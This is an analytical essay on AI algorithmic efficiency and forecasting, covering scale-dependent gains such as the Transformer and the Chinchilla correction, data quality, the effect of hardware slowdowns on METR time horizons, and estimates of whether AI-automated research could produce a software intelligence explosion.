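Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much compute the mistake wasted by assuming that Chinchilla's formula for error is correct and applying it to Kaplan's choices of model size and training data. With 10²³ FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens of text, while Chinchilla's gives one with about 15 billion parameters trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. By the same formula, a developer following Chinchilla could match the Kaplan model's error with about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, a roughly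 sevenfold gain in efficiency.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP the two rules perform almost identically, so the mistake wasted very little compute when Kaplan's team made it. The waste became large only as training runs grew. Finding the mistake also required a set of large training runs, which few organisations could afford.

### 63% a year, or nothing

Scale-dependent gains are a problem for the idea of a rate of progress. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains a modern mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, with the same method but more compute each time. They measure its efficiency gain against two older methods.

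The measured rate of efficiency improvement depends on the reference method, even when the models are the same. Against an LSTM, efficiency improves by about 63% a year because the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. (The exponents in the current version imply a rate closer to 75% if compute grows 4.2-fold a year.) Against an ordinary Transformer, the gain stays at 2-fold from the first year on, so the rate of improvement is zero.

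Both answers are right, but a forecaster who mixes them will get the wrong date. Suppose a capability threshold needs 100 times today's training compute with today's methods, and compute grows 4-fold a year, so the wait is 3.3 years. Measured in LSTM terms, effective compute grows 4 × 1.63 = 6.5-fold a year, but the gap to the threshold is also larger, about 500-fold, so the wait is still 3.3 years. Combining the 100-fold gap with the 6.5-fold growth gives 2.5 years, which is too early because it adds an improvement that today's methods already include.

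Byrnes goes a bit too far in concluding that the roughly eight-month halving time from *Algorithmic progress in language models* is mostly an artefact of the method. The fit includes compute as well as dates, so it should have found no progress if models trained with the same compute had never improved. But the formula gives LSTMs and Transformers the same slope, so large Transformers do better than it predicts from their compute. Since they are also the most recent models, the fit attributes the surplus to the passage of time. It therefore spreads the benefits of one real discovery, the Transformer, over years when no further discovery was needed to obtain them.

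Ho, who led the work behind the eight-month figure, mostly accepts this. He writes in the Epoch AI essay that scaling up just a few new algorithms could have produced the gains that researchers attributed to a steady stream of them.

### How much weight can the extrapolation bear?

The 3,360 figure depends on a very long extrapolation. In the first version of the study, the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and none of the runs used more than 10¹⁸, while the training compute assumed for 2023 is around 10²². The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, which are Nvidia chips from 2017. Ho calls the first version's projection to 10²³ "heroically extrapolating" and points out that the scale-dependence might itself change with scale.

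Gundlach and colleagues tested how much their result depends on the gap between the two exponents. When they keep the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, where they have data, and make the gap 25% smaller or larger, the total gain ranges from 485× to 35,860×. When they change the exponents without fixing the curves at a measured point, it ranges from 17× to 2.16 million×, although that test also shifts the curves away from the data. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in every case, so their share is much more reliable than the total. Given how widely the total varies, its coming within a factor of 7 of 22,000× isn't very impressive.

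The settings for the LSTM are another weak point. Developers stopped refining LSTMs years ago, so little has been published about how to scale them up. The team found that turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of the network during training, cut the error of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted curve, getting the same improvement by scaling up would take about 8 times as much compute, which equals the whole measured gap between the LSTM and the modern Transformer. If the LSTMs have other bad settings that matter more at larger sizes, some of the Transformer's growing advantage comes from those settings rather than from its architecture.

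Still, the basic finding is plausible. An earlier study of speech models also found that Transformers scale better than LSTMs, and simple arithmetic shows that the Kaplan correction depends on scale. Scale-dependent gains probably made up most of the progress in predicting text up to 2023. There is much less evidence about later progress or about capabilities other than predicting text.

The "frontier" in these calculations also follows the average trend for notable models, not the largest training runs. That trend reaches only about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in 2025, whereas the largest run of 2023 had already used about 10²⁵.

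### The case for data

None of these experiments varied the training data. Prediction error is a poor way to compare datasets because it depends on which text the model has to predict. A model trained on textbooks may be worse at predicting random web pages but better at nearly everything users want.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren (2025) argues that better data is the main source of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. His best example compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's Llama 2, which came out about two years earlier. He describes their architectures and training methods as practically identical, yet Qwen3 is vastly better. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data includes large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which are much closer to the tasks that benchmarks test.

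Beren compares this to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century. A child who has prepared for an exam since birth will outscore an equally bright child who has never seen one. Llama 2 can probably still recall more than newer models about things nobody tests, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

He also points to developers' spending. Scale AI and Surge AI, which hire people to write and label training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and he believes most of it came from big AI developers. Some of the money pays doctors and scientists to write questions with worked answers, and some pays for replicas of websites and computer systems in which models can practise.

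This argument is suggestive, but it doesn't measure anything, and Beren himself calls it "theoretically just vibes". Qwen3's dataset is bigger as well as better, so part of its advantage comes from more training compute. Spending on data shows that developers expect it to help, but it doesn't show how much compute it saves.

Other comparisons have the same ambiguity. In the discussion under Byrnes's post, a commenter noted that Gopher, which DeepMind trained in 2021, matches the score of two model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute. The commenter attributed this to better methods, while Byrnes replied that Gopher's dataset had about 20 times as much text from books. Both explanations fit, but the result at least shows that newer models don't always use compute more efficiently.

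Byrnes also tried to break down nanochat's 600-fold cost advantage over GPT-2. Besides the 6-fold from cheaper hardware, he suggests 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from running the chips more effectively and 8-fold from better data. These are guesses, which he chose so that the total would come to 600, but they illustrate how data could be the largest of several contributors.

### Crossing model recipes with datasets

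Beren proposed settling the question by training old and new designs on old and new data to see which change helps more. In September 2026 two researchers published a similar experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a published model recipe and a public dataset, then trained combinations of them with between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully open model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to pick useful pages from a scrape of the whole web.

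For each combination, the researchers tried several model sizes at every compute budget and kept the best. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, and worked out how much compute the 2019 version would have needed to reach the same score.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data raised efficiency 12.0-fold (1.51-fold a year), and six years of better recipes raised it 3.7-fold (1.24-fold a year). When both changed together, efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year.

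That joint rate is surprisingly low. At 1.57-fold a year, the combined gain over six years is about 15-fold, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 gives 44. The researchers describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores at one compute budget. But effects that add in benchmark scores don't necessarily multiply in compute, so a forecaster who wants the combined gain should use 15 rather than the product.

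The result is good evidence that data contributes to the efficiency gains at this scale, but the benchmarks favor the kind of text that recent datasets select for. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes research papers, legal opinions, patents and code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because such documents don't help much with general multiple-choice questions. The datasets could have ranked quite differently on a programming test.

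The experiments were also less likely to reveal the full value of the recipes. The researchers carefully tuned only the peak learning rate (how much each training step changes the parameters), and they say that the true uncertainty about recipes is larger than their error bars. One newer recipe, GPT-NeoX, scored below GPT-2 at the largest budget. Many recipe improvements are meant to keep huge training runs stable or make long documents practical to process, and these don't help a small model that would have trained successfully anyway. An innovation that makes a 10²⁶ FLOP run possible could be very useful and still have a measured efficiency gain of 1.

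This experiment and the MIT one are compatible, because each leaves out what the other found to be most important. The September experiment starts with GPT-2, which is already a Transformer, and picks the best model size for every recipe, so it can't measure the gains from the switch from LSTMs or the Kaplan correction. The MIT team kept the dataset fixed and measured prediction error, so their experiment couldn't measure the gains from better data. The unexplained part of the 22,000 doesn't measure data's contribution either. In a discussion of Beren's post, one of Gundlach's co-authors said the team doesn't claim that data explains the rest.

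### Do data gains survive at scale?

A 12-fold gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP could be much smaller in a frontier model, which uses millions of times as much compute. The choice of training text matters a lot for a small model because it can't store much, while a large model has room for mediocre text and may learn something from it.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared filtered and unfiltered training text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text. They trained models of different sizes on each version and on the unfiltered sample, passing over the same text repeatedly. With little compute, models trained on the unfiltered sample performed worst. With enough training, models of 330 million parameters or more performed better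 on the unfiltered sample than on any of the filtered versions.

When Mohri and colleagues added extra web pages with the words in random order to the training data, the larger models became better at predicting normal text. A shuffled sentence about France still contains "France" and "Paris", which is apparently enough for a large model to learn something.

Filtering thus helps small training runs most, whereas the Transformer helps large ones most. With enough compute, strict filtering becomes worse than no filtering because it leaves too little text. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection could beat using one standard filter from about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 100,000 times the compute of the largest run of 2023, so filtering should still help developers today.

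There is also some evidence of large gains from better data above 10¹⁹ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of datasets at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. Its creators claim a 10-fold gain for their best dataset, although most of the common datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other. It seems reasonable to expect frontier developers to get less than 12-fold from the same kind of filtering, but nobody has measured how much less.

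### Post-training

Neither experiment includes post-training, the source of much of the progress since 2024. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories, because it is a new training method but also depends on data, in the form of a large supply of suitable problems.

It probably depends on scale too. Training can only strengthen successful attempts if the model sometimes succeeds, and Forethought notes that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Forethought thinks a strong dependence on scale is likely but finds no conclusive evidence for it. A clean experiment would be difficult because the result also depends on every earlier stage of training.

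Ho thinks that data and scale-dependence both matter, and that neither fully explains the numbers. In the Epoch AI essay he observes that capabilities improved during the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent gains do, because those appear only as training runs get bigger. But some studies still find very fast progress after trying to exclude distilled models, which should remove one of the largest data effects. Ho's view seems about right. The evidence best supports the view that scale-dependent gains dominated up to about 2023 and that data and post-training have mattered more since, though no experiment has tested this directly at frontier scale.

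### What each source implies for a forecast

Small improvements that work equally well at every scale are the easiest to forecast with. They fit the formula E = C × A, and a developer keeps the benefit whatever happens to its supply of chips. They also seem to be the slowest source of efficiency gains, adding perhaps 20 to 30% a year.

Scale-dependent gains arrive only if training compute keeps growing. A forecast that combines a historical efficiency rate with slower compute growth will therefore be too optimistic unless it also lowers the efficiency rate. Past gains of this kind are also a weak guide to the size of the next one. Forethought suggests that each new level of compute may make different innovations worthwhile, and these could be less valuable than the Transformer or considerably more valuable.

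Data can improve without a new algorithm or a larger training run, so data gains could continue through a chip shortage. But most of the datasets in the September experiment are different selections from the same web archive, and the gains from choosing more carefully from a fixed collection are limited. If the data gains in that experiment stopped while recipes kept improving at 1.24-fold a year, efficiency would rise 2.9-fold over the next five years, compared with 9.5-fold at the joint rate of 1.57-fold a year.

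Developers who run out of existing data can pay for new data, so the limit is partly financial. Beren sees the need for so much expert-written material as a reason to expect AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can) later, since covering every human skill this way would be slow and extremely expensive. One reply to his post draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that companies could keep finding skills that models lack and building data to teach them, and that this would get cheaper as models learned to generalise and took over some of the work. The disagreement depends on how much training on one task improves performance on others, and developers have published very little that would help outsiders estimate this.

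## Would efficiency keep improving if hardware growth slowed?

There is no direct historical evidence on this question, because computing power grew quickly throughout the years for which researchers have measured efficiency. Developers might have found better methods at the same pace without the extra chips. But if the chips made those methods possible, slower chip growth would also slow efficiency gains.

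### Why better methods might need more chips

Researchers need chips to find out which ideas work. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI. Developers can identify these only by running larger tests, which is one reason OpenAI spent far more on experimental compute (computing power for research runs) in 2024 than on final training runs.

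Tests on small models can also fail to show that an idea is useful. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs. When researchers introduced it in 2019, they tested it mainly on small models that already had plenty of memory, so its value became clear only as models grew.

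Josephson calls an innovation compute-independent if it already helps small models and keeps helping larger ones, and compute-dependent if it helps only with a lot of compute. His team at the University of Chicago tested several techniques on a model with 165 million parameters, about a ninth the size of the full GPT-2. Three compute-independent techniques together improved efficiency 3.5-fold, while multi-query attention did not improve training efficiency. Josephson estimates that the Transformer improves efficiency 10- to 50-fold at large scale, and that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain.

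The 99% figure is a rough guess. The team didn't test the techniques at several scales, and nearly all the compute-dependent advances it found were the Transformer and its derivatives. Still, the figure is consistent with the MIT experiments, in which two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the efficiency gain up to 2023.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an extreme case of scale-dependence:

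capability = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms improve the model while their quality, A, is smaller than training compute, T. Once A exceeds T, further improvements to the algorithms have no effect until training runs get larger.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that this problem may look worse in past data than it really is, because researchers who expected bigger training runs every year had good reason to look for methods that suit big runs. If chips became scarce, researchers would look harder for methods that suit small runs, as academic labs already do, though nobody knows how much they would find.

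### A model in which efficiency depends entirely on compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what full dependence would mean for METR's time horizon. They start from effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the 50% time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and F is any smooth function. Another equation describes how research improves efficiency:

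dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experimental compute. The exponent λ determines how much research speeds up as E grows, and β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find as efficiency improves. The equation leaves out researchers because Whitfill and colleagues assume compute is the bottleneck.

Dividing both sides by A shows that efficiency's growth rate is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experimental compute grows steadily, efficiency's growth rate settles at the level where the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast. With g for growth rates on a logarithmic scale, this gives:

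g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

The growth rate of effective compute is g_C + g_A. Multiplying it by γ, the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises 1%, gives the growth rate of the horizon. If training and experimental compute both grow at the same rate g, the result is:

g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

The time horizon and OpenAI's research and development compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, so γ must have been roughly constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

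Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With compute growing 4-fold a year, these values imply that the horizon doubles about every 7 months, which matches METR's trend for 2019 to 2025. Halving growth on a logarithmic scale means going from 4-fold to 2-fold a year:

| Case | Compute grows | Efficiency grows | Horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
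| Before the slowdown | 4× a year | 3.7× a year | 6.8 months |
| After it, with full dependence | 2× a year | 1.9× a year | 13.6 months |
| After it, with no dependence | 2× a year | 3.7× a year | 9.1 months |

When hardware growth slows, progress slows even if efficiency doesn't depend on compute, but about two thirds of the increase in doubling time comes from that dependence.

Efficiency growth would slow gradually, because researchers would still have easy ideas left relative to their computing power. If λ is 1, growth would take about seven months to fall halfway from its old rate to its new one. If compute stopped growing altogether, efficiency would keep improving, but more and more slowly.

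The main model leaves out researchers, but including them changes the result only slightly. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human labour to the research equation and assume the number of staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then reduces horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% in the main model. They appear to have swapped the weights of labour and compute in this calculation, but the reduction is between about 43% and 47% with either weighting.

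### What their test can show

In this model, the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute for models built with the same methods. The slope should be the same for every family of models.

Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two such families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR normally would, and inferred the other horizons from benchmark scores. Fitting a single slope to all 30 data points gave an R² of 0.906, where 1 would mean identical slopes and a perfect fit.

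The points levelled off for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the biggest had relatively little text for its size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with what a well-balanced training run would have needed to reach the same prediction error. This raised the R² to 0.949.

The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two model families. It tests only the link between training compute and the horizon. Every model in a family has the same A, so the test can't show whether A depends on experimental compute. The same straight lines would appear if researchers improved efficiency at a fixed pace regardless of hardware growth.

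### A one-month horizon in 2033

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed chips would keep getting cheaper at the 2018–2025 rate. In this scenario, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its old pace until about 2028, then slows.

A one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, it arrives about seven years later than on that trend. The delay is longer because the 80% horizon is shorter at any given time, so more of its growth to one month must happen after 2028.

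The levelling off in the Llama and Qwen data might also be real. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute grows, the delay to a one-week horizon rises from two years to seven. They call the scenario mainly illustrative, and it is best read as showing how sensitive the date is to a slowdown.

OpenAI's later plans make little difference here. They could mean that its computing power grows about 3.5-fold a year to 2027, but the scenario already includes fast growth until 2028. To remove the delay, OpenAI would have to sustain that growth into the 2030s. If its compute instead grew 1.8- to 2.5-fold a year, the likely range for the world's total compute, full dependence would lengthen the doubling time from 7 months to between about 11 and 17 months.

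### The acceleration since 2024

The model's assumption that the time horizon grows at a constant rate held up less well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted results up to six months ahead. On three measures, including METR's time horizon, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models brought a sudden jump and a trend two to three times as steep.

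If horizon growth were strictly proportional to compute growth, a trend two to three times as steep would have required compute to grow 16- to 64-fold a year. OpenAI's compute grew only about 4-fold a year through 2024 and 2025, so something else must have sped up progress.

Slower compute growth could still slow progress. Developers were able to expand reinforcement learning quickly without many more chips because they started out doing so little of it, but they can't keep doing that indefinitely. The speed-up could therefore fade even if researchers are as inventive as before.

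The acceleration may also be narrower than the headline suggests. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. The fourth, based on unusual machine-learning problems that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for it, so a change in trend would have been hard to detect.

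### Progress on limited hardware

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, is the usual example of progress without many chips. DeepSeek had to work around American export controls, and its final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a less powerful version of the H100. According to Josephson, Meta used about 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, roughly 11 times as many. DeepSeek-V3 still reached frontier-level performance by using a more compact form of attention, a mixture-of-experts design and lower-precision arithmetic.

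DeepSeek's example shows that a developer with limited hardware can be very efficient at a given moment. It is much weaker evidence that efficiency would keep improving for years if the whole industry's hardware stopped growing. DeepSeek built on the Transformer and other ideas that richer companies had already tested at scale. Josephson adds that its most important innovations were compute-dependent, so they might have looked unpromising to a developer with far fewer chips. The training hours for the final run also exclude the experiments that led to it.

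The capability gains of 2025 are more informative because they came without much growth in the training compute of leading models. They suggest that efficiency can improve without bigger training runs. But improvements could still depend on compute for experiments, since OpenAI's total research and development compute roughly tripled that year. A slowdown in chip supply would eventually affect both training and experimental compute.

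Josephson also reports an objection from Tom Davidson of Forethought, who argues that researchers may be able to extrapolate from small experiments, since algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though only a few companies can afford very large runs. Josephson replies that "small" now means dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most researchers could use a few years ago. Both points seem right. Researchers probably don't need frontier-sized runs to test every idea, but the size of a useful test has been growing along with the size of frontier runs.

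### When AI systems do the research

Whitfill and colleagues assume that AI systems cannot do the work of human researchers. If AI could, research labour could grow quickly without new chips, and better AI would help produce even better AI.

Analyses of this question usually hold compute constant and assume that AI systems do all the research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that research labour is then proportional to the level of software, so doubling efficiency effectively doubles the research workforce.

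What happens next depends on the returns to research, r = λ/β, where λ now applies to all research inputs rather than compute alone. Doubling the cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. The next doubling of efficiency therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last one, and twice as many researchers are available to do it. The time it takes changes by a factor of:

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

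Progress accelerates if r is above 1, a case people call a software intelligence explosion, and slows if r is below 1. If r is 2, for example, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before. If r is 0.5, each takes twice as long, although AI systems are still improving their successors.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated r in two ways. The first used the number of published papers to measure research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimates were above 1 in all three fields, but the ranges were wide and extended below 1. Papers are also a poor measure of effort. For example, a count of language papers misses the computer vision work that inspired a technique used in the Transformer.

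Their other estimate uses OpenAI's inputs after November 2022. Its compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while efficiency in the field grew 3-fold. From the division of spending, they gave compute about two thirds of the weight and labour one third. Using natural logarithms of the growth rates:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.95

That is almost exactly on the boundary, but it describes a company whose labour and compute were both growing, whereas only labour grows in a software intelligence explosion. If labour has a constant weight of one-third, r falls by a factor of three.

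The result also depends on how fast efficiency has been improving. Anson Ho now favours 10-fold a year, which raises r. But if half of past gains needed larger training runs, a possibility that Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers, r falls by half. Combining these adjustments gives:

| Assumption | r if efficiency grows 3× a year | r if it grows 10× a year |
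|---|---|---|
| No compute bottleneck | 0.95 | 2.0 |
| Experimental compute fixed | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Experimental compute fixed, half of past gains needed larger runs | 0.16 | 0.33 |

If the weights are right, acceleration on fixed hardware therefore seems unlikely, even at the faster rate. But the weights come from how companies divide spending between people and chips today, and they might not apply to a workforce of millions of AI systems. The calculation also treats better AI as more researchers of the same quality. Ho and Whitfill point out that endless copies of GPT-2 would be little use, and that nobody knows how much a more intelligent researcher adds.

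### How hard is the compute limit?

Giving labour a constant weight implies that enough extra labour can always make up for missing compute. An alternative formula allows for a hard limit:

research input = (½ L^ρ + ½ E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is labour and E is experimental compute. When ρ is negative, neither can fully replace the other. With ρ = −0.2 and unlimited labour, the L term disappears and research speeds up by a factor of 2⁵ = 32. Davidson (2025) gives a figure of about 30 in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. Even if limited compute eventually stopped the acceleration, a great deal of progress could happen first.

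In the discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a commenter objected that the ratio of labour to compute has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard bottleneck. Davidson accepted this as a reason to think that ρ is closer to zero, which would weaken the limit. He found it less convincing if researchers need experiments close to frontier size, because each of these requires more compute as the frontier advances.

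AI researchers could also save compute by designing experiments more carefully. It is not yet clear from the data how well labour substitutes for compute. Cunningham and colleagues note that an attempt to estimate this from changes in relative prices was inconclusive.

A large AI workforce may run into other limits before it runs out of compute. Some discoveries have to happen in sequence, and experiments take time to finish. The standard equation includes neither limit, so it predicts nearly instant progress from a large enough workforce. Epoch AI argued in a July 2026 report that the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining research could delay an explosion even after automation.

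AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training has two necessary steps that use equal amounts of compute. If AI systems cut the compute for one step to almost nothing and leave the other unchanged, total efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, in which AI quickly improves whatever is easy to measure and progress then slows until the rest improves.

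### Would data run out first?

Better data may be the largest source of recent efficiency gains, and it doesn't obviously require more chips. Ho suggests that AI systems might keep improving just by building better environments for reinforcement learning. But in their 2025 essay, he and Whitfill wrote that an intelligence explosion could be less likely if most progress turned out to come from data.

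Forethought argues the optimistic side in detail. Developers have so far improved data mostly by drawing on what people already know. Once AI systems surpass human experts, they have to create better examples themselves, which takes more computation. New techniques are another problem. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of human-written explanations and programs, but no comparable material would exist for a method that an AI system invented last week.

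Forethought expects these problems to slow the feedback loop by less than a factor of two, but not stop it. It argues that they slow every generation by the same proportion, so even if every step takes 50% longer, each can still be faster than the last. That is valid if the proportion stays constant, but Forethought has little evidence that it would. Creating useful data might get steadily harder as models move further beyond human knowledge.

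The same essay is more cautious about efficiency gains that depend on scale, and says this dependence could very plausibly block an explosion. So training compute is a possible limit even in one of the stronger arguments that efficiency can improve independently of hardware growth.

### Evidence from AI-assisted research

By 2026 AI systems were doing enough research work to make some measurement possible. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities to see whether the feedback loop sustains itself:

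- the growth in efficiency produced by growth in research effort, which they set at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year
- the growth in research effort produced by more capable AI
- the growth in capability produced by better efficiency, which they estimate at 6.5

The capability measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The 6.5 means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, which requires an increase of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

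Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to software engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff later reported a 4-fold productivity gain from using Claude, which is about 9% per point when spread over 16 points (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues consider the 4-fold figure very likely too high, and it comes from a survey about Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8.

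The 9% estimate could easily be several times too high, because faster engineers don't make experiments run faster. If labour supplies a third of research input, a 4-fold gain in labour raises total research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point instead of 9%. The 15% threshold, however, is based on efficiency growing 3-fold a year. If efficiency grew 10-fold a year, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. The calculation therefore doesn't settle whether progress is self-sustaining, though the 3% figure makes it look unlikely.

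AI use is rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

Measures closer to research output show smaller changes than spending does. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Technical workers in a METR survey reported productivity gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. In Anthropic's tests of research decisions, Mythos Preview made a better choice than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.

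Research by AI agents working alone seems to run out of easy improvements quickly. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contributors try to shorten the training of a small language model. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people had already made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took people about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour. It gave six AI models a highly optimised version and a budget of up to $10,000. The agents found some improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars.

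*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples and leaves the rest. If that holds generally, extra AI labour would bring a temporary boost. But a single, heavily optimised task isn't much to generalise from, and a better model may be able to find harder improvements.

The evidence doesn't rule out a rapid acceleration. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the economists who produced the 9% estimate write that the evidence for any one bottleneck is not overwhelming. Ho leans against an explosion because he expects compute limits to be strong, but he still sees about a 15% chance that efficiency will improve by five orders of magnitude in a year once AI research is automated.

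### How much dependence to assume

The evidence best supports the view that efficiency gains depend partly on hardware growth. Developers spend most of their research compute on experiments, and the largest known innovation works better at scale, so complete independence is hard to believe. The acceleration since 2024 is hard to reconcile with full dependence. METR's finding about Anthropic's faster progress in 2026 is also evidence against full dependence, though it covers only one company.

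Ho and Whitfill's weights give a rough estimate of the effect. If the growth rate of compute halved, from 3.7-fold to 1.9-fold a year, while research staff kept growing 2.3-fold, growth in research inputs would fall by 38%, and a 3-fold annual efficiency gain would become about 2-fold. The gain would be 1.7-fold if efficiency progress depended entirely on compute, and would stay at 3-fold if it didn't depend on compute at all.

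AI labour should make up for some of the missing compute, so a reasonable central range for efficiency improvement in a slowdown of that size is 2- to 2.5-fold a year. This range warrants only modest confidence because the weights come from one company and haven't been tested in a slowdown. If compute stopped growing entirely and AI systems added nothing, efficiency would improve only about 1.3-fold a year by the same calculation.

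## How do the two uncertainties combine into a forecast date?

If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by a constant factor every year, effective compute does too. It follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so a forecaster needs only one division to find the date when it reaches a capability threshold.

Let E₀ be the effective compute of today's best model and E* the effective compute that the threshold requires. The requirement gap, in orders of magnitude, is G = log₁₀(E*/E₀). Let h be the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor of training compute, and a the same for algorithmic efficiency. After t years, effective compute is E₀ × 10^((h + a)t). It equals the requirement when (h + a)t = G, so the arrival time is:

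T = G / (h + a)

Epoch AI's 2023 model applies the same test year by year, with C split into spending on the training run and FLOP per dollar.

Suppose G is 6, so reaching the threshold takes a million times the effective compute of today's best model. The dates below count from the end of 2026.

| Training compute | Efficiency | h + a | Years | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× a year | 3× a year | 1.08 | 5.6 | mid-2032 |
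| 2× a year | 3× a year | 0.78 | 7.7 | autumn 2034 |
| 4× a year | 10× a year | 1.60 | 3.7 | autumn 2030 |
| 2× a year | 1.7× a year (falls in proportion) | 0.54 | 11.1 | early 2038 |

The second and fourth rows describe the same hardware slowdown. If efficiency keeps growing 3-fold, the slowdown adds about two years to the wait. If efficiency growth is proportional to hardware growth, both logarithms halve, so the wait doubles.

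A gap of 6 orders of magnitude is close to what one published model implies. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, assumes that the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows on a logarithmic scale. Raising the share from 50% to 73% takes between a 4.5-fold and a 67-fold increase in effective compute. Kwa puts the share in January 2026 at 25 to 50%. With the middle values of both ranges, the share reaches 99% after effective compute grows by another 6.3 orders of magnitude. He assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year and efficiency initially grows 5-fold a year, so the formula gives 5.7 years, or September 2031.

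The median in Kwa's full model is 2032, about a year later than the simple formula gives. The full model also lets automation speed up research and assumes that compute growth slows after 2029. The two dates are close because these effects partly offset each other.

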